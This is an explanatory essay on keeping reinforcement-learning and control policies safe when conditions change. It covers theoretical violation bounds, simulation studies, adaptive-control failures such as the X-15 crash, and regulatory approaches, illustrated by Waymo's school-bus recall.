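The earlier bound on the safety score gives a rough idea of the possible gain. A fixed policy with a margin of 5 points over 100 steps stays safe as long as the next-state probabilities shift by no more than 0.002 in total. If they drift by 0.0001 a day in the same direction, the guarantee holds for only 20 days. If an operator refits the policy every week, the probabilities drift by only 0.0007 between revisions, which can lower the score by at most 1.7 points. The margin then has to cover only that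 weekly drift, however long the system stays in service.

This calculation assumes that every revision restores the full margin. For that to happen, a safe policy must exist under the new conditions, recent data must be good enough to find it, and the revision must not introduce a new fault.

### A price on unsafe behaviour

Ding and Lavaei were the first to prove that a learning algorithm can limit its total constraint violation while rewards, safety scores and transition probabilities all change. The algorithm runs for M episodes of H steps each. It is not given the transition probabilities, receives rewards and safety scores only for the actions it takes, and must act while it learns.

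The algorithm turns the two aims, reward and safety, into one by putting a price on unsafe behaviour. For a policy π and a price μ ≥ 0, it tries to make

V_r + μ(V_g − b)

as large as possible, with V_r, V_g and b defined as before. At a price of zero, only reward counts. As the price rises, the learner gives up more reward for each point of safety.

The learner changes the policy slightly at the start of each episode. For every action in every state, it has two estimates, Q_r and Q_g, of the reward and safety score it can expect over the rest of the episode. It multiplies the action's old probability by exp(α(Q_r + μQ_g)), where α is a small step size and μ is the weight on safety, then rescales the probabilities in each state so that they add up to 1. For example, near the end of a trip, driving on might have an estimated reward of 6 and a safety score of 4, while slowing down has 5 and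 6. Driving on has the higher combined score when μ is 0 (6 against 5), but slowing down does when μ is 1 (11 against 10). The switch happens at μ = 0.5.

After running the episode, the learner adjusts the safety weight μ. The simpler version of the algorithm adds η(b − V_g) to μ, where b is the required safety score, V_g is the estimated score and η is 1/√M for M episodes. It keeps the result between zero and a cap. With 10,000 episodes, η is 0.01. If the estimated score is 85 and the requirement is 90, μ rises by 0.05 per episode and, starting from zero, reaches the switching point of 0.5 after ten episodes. Once the score exceeds 90, μ falls.

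The learner then updates its estimates and deliberately inflates each one with a bonus, which is larger where it has less data. Without the bonus, the learner might never retry an action that went badly in its first few trials, even if that action had become the best one. The bonus also applies to the safety score, so the learner treats an unfamiliar action as safer than the evidence suggests until it has tried the action often enough to correct the estimate. The inflated safety score also goes into the price, which can stay too low while the learner has the least data.

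The algorithm handles change by restarting on two timers. The first makes it discard all data collected before a certain episode, because old data describe an environment that no longer exists. The second resets the policy so that every action is equally likely again. The second timer runs for about (M/B)^(2/3) episodes, where M is the total number of episodes and B is the total variation over them. For M = 10,000, the policy resets every 100 episodes if B = 10 and every 25 if B = 80. More frequent resets help the algorithm track change but leave it less time to learn.

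Both timers depend only on elapsed time, not on whether anything has changed. After each reset, a car would be as likely to accelerate towards an obstacle as to brake. No operator would allow this on a road, so the algorithm is better understood as a proof of what learning can achieve in the long run than as a design for a controller.

### Two assumptions and a bound

No algorithm can guarantee safety if the environment can change arbitrarily, so Ding and Lavaei require at least one of two assumptions about the constraint to hold.

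One version of the algorithm requires knowing in advance how much the safety scores and transition probabilities will vary within each period between restarts. Some policy must also satisfy the constraint in every episode, though it may only just do so. The best weight on the constraint may then have no upper limit, so the algorithm adds a term that pulls the weight towards zero. The paper suggests this version for energy systems and supply chains, which usually have demand forecasts.

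The alternative is to assume strict feasibility, meaning that in every episode some policy beats the safety threshold b by at least a known amount γ (V_g ≥ b + γ). The learner does not need to know which policy does so. The optimal weight on the safety constraint (its Lagrange multiplier) is then at most H/γ, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 steps and γ = 5, that limit is 20, and the algorithm caps the weight it uses at twice the limit. This version needs no forecast for each period, but it rules out episodes in which every available policy is unsafe or only barely safe, such as when a car travelling at 25 m/s on a wet road is already 50 m from an obstacle.

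Under both assumptions, the learner must also know the total variation B, or an upper limit on it. B consists of B_Δ, a variation budget of the kind described earlier, and B_*, the sum of the changes in the best policy. These changes can be large even when the environment changes only slightly.

If the numbers of states and actions are finite, strict feasibility gives the bound

total violation ≤ C × M^(2/3) × B^(1/3).

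The factor C contains constants, logarithms and (1/γ) × S^(2/3) × A^(1/3) × H^(5/2), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Dividing by M bounds the average violation per episode at C × (B/M)^(1/3). The next table shows how (B/M)^(1/3) varies.

| Episodes M | (B/M)^(1/3) if B stays at 10 | (B/M)^(1/3) if B = M/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
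| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the total variation B is fixed, as when a new motorway permanently alters a city's traffic, the bound on the average violation shrinks as the learner gains experience, but halving it takes eight times as many episodes. If the city keeps changing at the same rate, B grows in proportion to the number of episodes M, and the bound stays constant. The learner may still improve, because an upper bound can be loose. But the theorem does not guarantee improvement over time under steady, continuing change, which is the main reason for wanting an adaptive policy.

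The factor C also matters. In a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps, γ = 1 and B = 1, the violation in one episode cannot exceed 10 points, because the threshold cannot exceed H. If constants and logarithms are ignored, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after about 6 million episodes. The algorithm might do far better, but the theorem gives an operator no guarantee of that.

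### Safe episodes that offset unsafe ones

The total violation in these theorems is the sum of b − V_g over all episodes, or zero if that sum is negative. An episode that scores above the threshold b can therefore offset one that scores below it. If b is 90, nine episodes that score 92 cancel one that scores 72, and the total violation is zero.

Ding and Lavaei defend the sum, in which a surplus can offset a shortfall, with the example of balancing supply and demand. A warehouse that runs short one week and has a surplus the next may be doing its job, and the same is true of a reservoir or a large battery. Even in the energy system, though, this argument applies only to what operators can store. A later surplus does not undo a voltage collapse, just as a week of careful driving does not undo a collision. Ding and Lavaei also give a practical reason for using the sum. The changing constraint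 is not known in advance, so the learner may be unable to satisfy it in every episode.

Wei and colleagues improve on the bound with an algorithm that brings the total violation down to zero once the number of episodes is large enough. One version works even when the variation budget is unknown. To reach zero, the algorithm targets a level slightly above the threshold, and later surpluses make up for earlier shortfalls. To handle an unknown budget, it tries different restart periods, tracks how well each performs, and gradually favours the best. Learning is slower as a result. The violation is still summed over episodes, so "zero violation" can include many unsafe ones.

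The number of episodes that counts as "large enough" is also very high. For the toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps and a feasibility margin of one point, the main theorem requires about 10^56 episodes. That number comes from the method of proof, and violations might cancel out much sooner in practice, but no operator will ever run enough episodes for the guarantee to apply.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) remove this offsetting in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* by adding up only the shortfalls. The ten episodes in the example above then have a total violation of 18 instead of zero. Their algorithm keeps this stricter total to roughly √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C, unrelated to the factor C in the earlier bound, measures how much the environment changes. If the environment doesn't change,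 the average violation per episode over 10,000 episodes is on the order of 0.01, before constants. If the learner does not know C, it runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C, and a master procedure chooses which copy to follow.

The stricter guarantee is most useful for short interruptions and least useful for continual change, because of how C is defined. C is the sum, over all episodes, of the distance between the current average rewards or safety costs and the single fixed set of values that fits best overall. Suppose one safety cost rises by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes and stays there. The variation budget B is only 0.1, but C is 500, so the bound on the average violation over those episodes is at least 0.05. In a longer run, the new cost becomes the best reference and C stays at 500, so the bound on the average shrinks again. If the cost instead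 keeps switching between the two values and spends half its time at each, C grows in proportion to T and the bound on the average never falls below 0.05. If the cost rises by 0.1 for just ten episodes and then returns to normal, C is only 1.

Stradi and colleagues' method also requires the transition probabilities to stay the same, so only the rewards and constraints can change. It can handle a speed limit that drops near a school, but not a road that becomes slippery. It therefore solves the offsetting problem for only some of the changes that make a fixed policy unsafe.

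### The first simulation tests

Researchers have tested other adaptive methods in simulation, mostly without guarantees of this kind. The tests from 2020 to 2023 are dated because they used small learners and simple simulators, but they introduced ideas that later work still uses.

Chandak and colleagues' SPIN algorithm tests every policy change before making it. It splits past data into two parts, using one to search for a promising candidate policy and the other to estimate how the candidate and the current policy would each have performed in past episodes. It then fits a trend to each policy's estimates and extends both trends into the future. SPIN estimates each forecast's uncertainty by randomly flipping the signs of the fitting errors to create many alternative histories, then forecasting from each one. It adopts the candidate only if a pessimistic forecast for the candidate beats an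 optimistic forecast for the current policy.

In the diabetes test, the policy used a standard rule for the insulin dose before a meal:

dose = (current glucose − target glucose)/CF + meal size/CR.

CF is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, and CR is the amount of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 180 mg/dL, a target of 120 and a meal of 60 g, with CF = 50 and CR = 10. The dose is 7.2 units. If the patient becomes 25% more sensitive to insulin, the right dose falls to 5.8 units. The old rule would still give 7.2 units, leaving glucose about 90 mg/dL below target, at a dangerous 30 mg/dL. An adaptive controller has to revise CF and CR before this happens.

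SPIN started with a treatment policy close to the best one for the simulated patient's first day, as if a doctor had set it. The patient's body parameters moved back and forth during the test, which ran each of 1,000 combinations of the algorithm's settings once. The target was for no more than 5% of the policies used to be worse than the doctor's original, and SPIN stayed near it. A comparison algorithm also tested each change but assumed that the patient stayed the same. It improved treatment by a similar amount on average but exceeded the 5% target.

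The exact figures come from a second test, in which a simulated recommendation system faced customers with changing tastes. The table gives the percentage of policies that were worse than the starting policy.

| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test based on a forecast (SPIN) | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
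| No test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The test that assumed no change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made the data so noisy that the algorithm rarely had enough confidence to alter the policy, so it stayed safe by keeping the existing one. Under slow change, it had enough confidence to alter the policy, but its conclusions were wrong. This is a useful warning because slow change looks like the easy case. SPIN itself went slightly above 5% at the two higher speeds.

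In these results, a policy counts as safe if it is no worse than the original under the new conditions. If the patient changes so much that the original prescription is dangerous, an equally dangerous replacement would still count as safe. A clinical controller would also need an absolute limit, such as a minimum glucose level.

A controller can instead infer what kind of situation it is in. In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot arm that brings medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. The patient moved forward and turned their head at speeds chosen at random for each episode. A neural network inferred these movements from the episode so far and predicted the next states. The planner then chose actions based on the worst predicted outcomes. A second safety check used a simpler model,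 trained beforehand with a patient who did not move.

The researchers compared this method with three existing learning algorithms and with a version that lacked the second check, using ten random starts for each. Their method had fewer violations and earned more reward than the main adaptive rival, which retrained its network during use. Removing the second check raised the violation rate, especially early in training. Violations were most common when the patient's head moved forward quickly. The paper gives these results as charts, so the exact size of the differences is hard to state. The patient's speeds also stayed constant within an episode, so the test did not cover someone who suddenly leans towards the spoon.

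### Adaptation on a simulated grid

*AdapSafe* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) most clearly separates the effect of adaptation from that of other safety measures. It simulated the British power system as it might look in 2030. When a generator fails, the grid's frequency falls, and renewable plants must quickly adjust their output to stop the fall. With less heavy rotating machinery connected, the grid has less inertia and the frequency falls faster. The simulated tasks differed in inertia, the amount of lost power and the response of the remaining generators. The main safety constraint was that frequency must never fall more than 0.8 Hz below normal.

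AdapSafe combines a learner that adjusts to each new task with a safety filter that corrects the learner's actions. The filter limits how fast the grid's frequency may approach the boundary of its safe range, and becomes stricter as the boundary gets closer. For example, if the permitted speed is half the remaining distance per second, the frequency may fall by 0.1 Hz per second when it is 0.2 Hz from the boundary, but by only 0.01 Hz per second when it is 0.02 Hz away. The filter also updates its estimate of the grid's behaviour from recent data.

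The researchers ran 50 test tasks and counted how often the frequency fell below the limit.

| Controller | Adapts | Safety filter | Times below the limit | Deepest fall (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdapSafe | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.797 |
| Filter only | No | Yes | 12 | 0.825 |
| Adaptive learner only | Yes | No | 22 | 0.844 |
| Conventional adaptive controller | Yes | No | 54 | 0.947 |
| Plain learner | No | No | 57 | 0.833 |

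The filter reduced violations more than the adaptive learner did, but only the combination of the two eliminated them. The combination also used less power adjustment than the filter alone, whose average correction was more than twice as large. This is good evidence that adaptation and a filter can complement each other, but the conventional adaptive controller's 54 violations show that adaptation is not safe in itself.

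Even with no failures in 50 independent tasks, AdapSafe's true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. In the deepest fall, the frequency came within 0.003 Hz of the limit. The test tasks came from the same range of conditions as the training tasks, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar conditions. The filter's guarantee holds only if some action can keep the frequency within bounds. Otherwise, the calculation relaxes the constraint to find an answer. The simulation also treated the whole country as a single machine, and Wan and colleagues left a network of many machines to later work.

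### Tests from 2026

More recent tests are less encouraging about learners that must adapt repeatedly. Coursey and colleagues built three benchmark environments and tested safe reinforcement learning methods, continual learning methods, and combinations of the two. They found a conflict between staying within the safety constraints and avoiding catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Existing methods generally failed to do both.

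Forgetting earlier conditions is dangerous when they return. A car that spends the winter learning to brake on snow may no longer brake well on the first dry day of spring. The restarts in Ding and Lavaei's algorithm have a similar weakness, because they discard summer's data before the next summer. Keeping the old data is also risky, because the learner may apply it when conditions only look the same.

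Two studies from 2026 adapt the safety constraint as well as, or instead of, the policy. Both use highway-env, a simple driving simulator. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares forecast-based constraints with fixed ones in a merging task. The system forecasts traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise, then tightens the limits on following distance and acceleration before conditions change.

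The system also compares how fast conditions are expected to change with how fast it can adapt. It calculates the first by dividing the forecast change by the time until it happens, and estimates the second from the largest recent change it handled without an emergency action. If conditions are forecast to change twice as fast as it can adapt, the system acts more cautiously. A further rule spreads a budget of permitted risk over the remaining steps. With 10 points left for 100 steps, each action may normally use 0.1 points, but a forecast of dangerous traffic might cut this to 0.05.

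Tomashevskiy reports that adaptive constraints led to fewer violations than fixed constraints or none, with competitive reward, in steady traffic, in kinds of changing traffic seen in training and in kinds held back from it. The comparison with fixed constraints is the most important because it tests adaptation directly. But the system read the traffic conditions from the simulator, so the result shows that forecasts help when the system is given the correct current conditions. A real car would have to infer those conditions from its sensors, and earlier examples showed how much a wrong label can matter.

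The second study has more striking results but a weaker comparison. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports that adding an adaptive shield to a trained policy lowered the average collision rate across four driving tasks from 8.2% to 0.7%. The shield blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls as traffic gets denser or the risk budget runs down. The baseline had no shield, and a fixed shield might have prevented most of the same collisions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

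That shield is also a borderline case of an adaptive policy. The trained network doesn't change in use, and the threshold follows a fixed formula, so strictly speaking the system is a fixed policy with more inputs and a memory of the risk it has already taken. The same is largely true of the care robot's controller after training, when the network infers the patient's movements but its parameters no longer change. Evidence from such systems supports giving a policy better information more directly than it supports using a policy that changes itself in use.

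All these tests used simulations rather than real patients, grids or roads. A single author wrote both of the 2026 driving studies, and nobody else appears to have replicated them. A simulated collision rate of 0.7% would be far too high on a real road. At best, the tests show which ideas deserve a trial under harder conditions.

### How adaptation can cause a failure

The main objection to adaptive policies is that the mechanism that revises the policy can also fail. Aircraft engineers learned this early, when the third X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up on 15 November 1967 while returning from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft had flown more than sixty times with an adaptive flight control system.

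The system adjusted its gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to a given error in the aircraft's motion. The gain must be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain would produce violent movements in dense air. The system could not measure the surfaces' effect directly, so it kept raising the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then backed off. This let it adapt to changes in air density that were too large for any single gain setting.

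On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance interfered with the controls, and Adams, who probably misread an instrument, let the aircraft turn sideways. It went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound, and Adams came out of it at an altitude of about 36 km, upside down and in a steep dive. The control system then began a large oscillation in pitch and failed to lower its gain as the air grew denser. The control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could, which left Adams little control. The aircraft broke apart at about 19 km.

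The adaptive system did not start this accident, and the aircraft might not have been able to fly the mission at all with a fixed gain. But the system removed a chance of recovery. It had worked in gradual descents, where its search for the right gain could keep up. Conditions changed much faster in the dive, and the oscillation that the system used as its signal had become the problem.

Adaptation can also fail without any emergency. In 1985, the control theorist Charles Rohrs and his colleagues showed that standard adaptive controllers, which had been proved stable, could become unstable because of small details the proofs left out.

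Suppose a controller has to make an output y follow a target r by choosing an input u. The designers believe that the system obeys

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

and they use the rule u = θr − ky, where the controller adjusts θ and k in use. They want the output to respond about three times as fast as it would by itself, which requires k = 1 and θ = 1.5. According to their equation, the system is stable for every positive k.

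The real system also contains a fast lag, which dies out in a fraction of a second and seems too minor to include. With the lag, the behaviour of the system depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

The system is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17. The right value is 1, so the margin looks generous, and a fixed controller set to that value would work.

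The adaptive controller can drift across that margin. If the target is constant, the output settles at the right level whenever 2θ = 1 + 2k. Both k = 1 with θ = 1.5 and k = 17 with θ = 17.5 satisfy this, and the data do not favour either pair. The controller changes k in proportion to the error times the output. If the measured output has a small, persistent ripple, the ripple appears in both factors, and its square is never negative, so it keeps pushing k upward. The output stays close to the target for a long time, but when k passes 17, the system starts to oscillate at about 2.6 cycles per second, and the oscillation grows.

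The same weakness can occur in systems that have little to do with control theory. If a patient always eats a 60 g meal at a glucose level of 180 mg/dL, the data show only whether the total insulin dose was right, and many combinations of correction factor (CF) and carbohydrate ratio (CR) give the same dose. A controller could drift to a combination that works for this meal but gives the wrong dose when the patient skips it.

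Adaptation need not fail in Rohrs's example, since a target that varied enough would have let the controller distinguish the good pair from the dangerous one. But an operator usually wants a steady output, which provides little of the information the controller needs. The example also shows the limits of a proof, because the fast lag broke an assumption that had seemed harmless. The guarantees for adaptive learning also depend on assumptions, such as a complete list of states and a known variation budget, and nobody has shown what happens to the guarantees when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

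### Limits, filters and tests

Control engineers responded to such failures by restricting adaptation. In the example, capping k at 10 would keep the controller stable, provided that k also changes slowly. Another remedy is to stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise, which would prevent the ripple from changing k. A third is to pull the settings gently back towards their original values unless the data strongly support a change.

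Each of these reduces the controller's ability to adapt. If conditions change so much that the right value becomes 12, a controller capped at 10 can't reach it. To choose the cap, the designer also has to know roughly where instability begins, which requires a worst-case analysis of the dynamics that the model left out. Bounded adaptation therefore still needs worst-case design to set the safe range for the controller's settings, and the controller can adjust them freely within that range.

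A fixed safety filter restricts the learner's actions instead of its settings. The learner can change in any way, but the filter blocks any action that would break a rule such as the minimum following distance. Engineers then need to verify only the filter, which is usually much simpler than the learner. The care robot supports this idea, because its second check reduced violations even though it used a model that did not adapt. AdapSafe supports it less clearly, because its filter tuned itself. When Wan and colleagues tested five fixed settings in place of the self-tuning, the looser ones let the frequency fall too far, and none suited both the first seconds after a failure and the recovery.

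Like any other fixed policy, a fixed filter can become unsafe when conditions change. If it must cover wet roads as well as dry ones, it needs a worst-case distance, and the learner loses much of the freedom that made adaptation attractive. A filter can help only while a safe action remains, and the proof for Tomashevskiy's shield assumes that one always does.

The remaining reply is to test each change before it takes effect. In Chandak and colleagues' recommendation experiment, removing the test raised the share of unsafe policies from about 5–7% to about 38–40% whenever users' tastes were changing. No other measure in these studies has such a large and clearly isolated effect. A test also keeps the old policy in place when the evidence is weak, which guards against drift when the data are uninformative.

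But the old policy stays in service until the test has produced enough data, and a sudden change in conditions can make SPIN's forecasts badly wrong. SPIN also cannot evaluate a new policy from old data unless the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one prefers, so every action must keep some probability of being chosen. An online shop would therefore have to recommend an unlikely product occasionally. If the policy set insulin doses, a patient's dose would have to vary slightly at random, and a doctor would have to justify those variations as necessary to find a safer dose.

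## The case for a declared scope and checked revisions

The third answer is to keep the policy fixed without assuming that one version will last. The maker declares the conditions in which the policy is fit for use, stops using it when those conditions end, and changes it only by releasing a new version that has passed tests. Much of today's regulation of automated vehicles and medical software is based on this approach. The maker needs less foresight than in worst-case design, because it can start with narrow conditions and widen them later. And since the policy never changes between tests, a fault like the slow drift in Rohrs's adaptive controller cannot build up unnoticed.

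### The operational design domain

The declared scope of an automated vehicle is its operational design domain. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can include limits on weather, area and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. For example, a domain might cover mapped city streets at any hour, in any weather except snow and floods.

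Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), explains that a Level 4 system drives without a human ready to take over, but only within restricted areas or conditions. If something fails, the system must bring the car to a safe stop. Stopping also carries risks, as when the cars blocked traffic during San Francisco's power failures.

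In the United States, the maker largely sets this scope. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that NHTSA does not approve driving systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates if something goes wrong. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require prior approval, and the maker must describe the domain when applying.

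A domain is a coarse description, so conditions can become more dangerous without leaving it. In the earlier cut-in example, crowded roads made the car fail 100 times as often, but a domain of "city streets in dry weather" would have covered both quiet and crowded roads.

An operator can also narrow the domain when a fault appears, which is usually faster than repairing the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo did this before the construction-zone recall of June 2026. After six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo imposed restrictions again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service from 25 June. NHTSA's acknowledgement of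 the recall (2026) describes the interim measure as a modified scope. According to NHTSA, the flood recall also included operational changes as an interim remedy.

The restrictions removed the danger while they lasted, but the new software did not end the problem, since closed freeway lanes led to another recall in November. California's motor vehicle department also barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month, according to an unconfirmed report in Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

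### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new review. Repeating the review is slow for software that makers want to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

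Under the guidance, a plan contains a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The description lists each intended change precisely enough for the maker to test it. It also states whether the software will update itself and whether a change will reach every device or vary from one hospital to another. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks for the tests and what to tell users. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changed device compares with the original, and how one change might affect another.

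Suppose a program flags suspected bleeding in brain scans and detects 92% of cases. Its plan might allow yearly retraining if the new version detects at least 92% of bleeds in 1,000 scans it has never processed and meets a separate minimum for each make of scanner. The maker could then raise the program's accuracy or add a new scanner without another review. It could not use the plan to make the program recommend treatment, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules.

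If the FDA authorises a plan under which the program retrains itself, the program is an adaptive policy that changes only within limits the agency has reviewed. The law also guards against a long series of small changes. A maker who seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the existing device's version from before any changes under the plan.

The tests in a plan can lose their value if the maker repeats them too often. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a maker who tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. A sound protocol must therefore limit how often the maker reuses the same test data.

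### Why fixed versions help

The strongest argument for this approach is that engineers can test, trace and withdraw each version. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. If all the cars run the same software, engineers can pool those miles as evidence about one policy. They would have fewer than 700 miles a week of evidence per policy, on average, if each of 3,000 cars had adapted in its own way.

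Tracing is just as important after a failure. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asks which software version was in use in each incident, when and why Waymo made each relevant change since March 2020, and whether it withdrew the earlier version. A company can answer these questions only if it has kept its versions distinct. If a policy changed after every trip, investigators would first have to reconstruct the version in use at the time of the incident.

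Once engineers have traced a fault to a version, they can remove that version from every vehicle. An operator with thousands of slightly different policies would have to find out which of them shared the fault.

### The school-bus recall

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers must generally stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

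NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, attributes this to a feature that keeps cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, its software could classify the car as an obstruction and make it move off. The feature was old, but according to Waymo, the violations began only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Presumably the old method usually predicted that the bus would stay put, while the new one sometimes predicted that it was trying to leave.

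The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, close to students getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

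Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in the rate of such events. On 30 October the company decided on an urgent fix, which it deployed in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided to file one on 2 December, after the fix was fully deployed. Federal rules had not required anyone outside the company to approve either the August release or the November fix.

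Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had counted six. The total of 25 is about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, which may be because some violations did not lead to a citation. But Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the August release. If any of its cases came before that release, older versions also passed buses, for a different reason.

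### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers, reports that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo said on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the updates, because the rollout continued until 17 November.

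The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have removed about a third of each school day from the operational design domain. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses for a four-hour test with two cars in a parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that further violations brought the total to 24 by mid-January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as claiming a "material improvement" since the update.

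Austin's figures only weakly support that claim. Excluding the holidays, the five new violations occurred over about five weeks of school, or one a week, compared with the district's earlier average of 1.5. At the old rate, seven or eight would be expected, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In Atlanta, the count rose from six to nine by late January (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

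At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus picking up students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and nobody crashed. Correcting the prediction software alone could not have prevented this error, because the car had stopped and then acted on a wrong answer. NHTSA's definition of the system under investigation includes related systems off the vehicle, so a check of a new version arguably has to include the remote staff and the questions that cars send them.

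The NTSB's preliminary report, released in March 2026, gives no probable cause for the January incident. The investigation opened in January and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, so a final report may not appear until early 2027.

NHTSA closed its evaluation in November 2026 and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is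 confidential.

We can learn little about whether the fix helped from the fact that a "majority" of the incidents came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. About nine weeks of school passed between the release's wide deployment in mid-September and the end of the rollout, and about 35 more passed before the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If the actual share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by about 60%, though this estimate ignores changes in fleet size. Still, any violations after 17 November mean the fix did not restore full compliance.

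Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes about 20 weeks of school, so at the winter rate of one violation a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 20 violations. If Waymo's claim is correct and the police enforced the law as before, something Waymo changed probably worked. But a citation requires someone to record and report the violation, and the first known event did not lead to a citation.

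Waymo also argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. The Austin school district's police force told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Neither side's figures settle the question, because Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than one person does. The right comparison is violations per stopped bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car encountered a stopped bus.

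### How a revision can break an old constraint

In the school-bus case, the buses behaved as they had the year before but the policy changed, whereas the car on the wet road faced new conditions under the same policy. The safety score V_g depends on both the policy and the conditions, so a change in either can use up the safety margin.

The earlier bound has a close counterpart for revisions. Suppose the new version changes the probabilities of the actions in each state by at most ε_π in L1 distance, while the environment stays the same. The same backward reasoning gives

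change in V_g ≤ H(H + 1)ε_π/4.

The factor is H + 1 instead of H − 1 because a different action can also lower the score at the current step. Over 100 steps, a revision that changes half a percent of decisions in each state (ε_π = 0.01) could lower the score by up to 25 points out of 100. As before, such a large loss requires permanent failures, but engineers still cannot assume a revision is safe just because it is small.

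Average performance can also hide the fault. Suppose a new prediction method halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, so that errors in a million predictions fall from 20,000 to 10,000. If only 100 of the million predictions concern stopped school buses, the new method could get half of those wrong with no visible effect on the average. A new predictor can therefore pass its tests and still cause trouble when another part of the software, such as the priority-vehicle feature, relies on its output.

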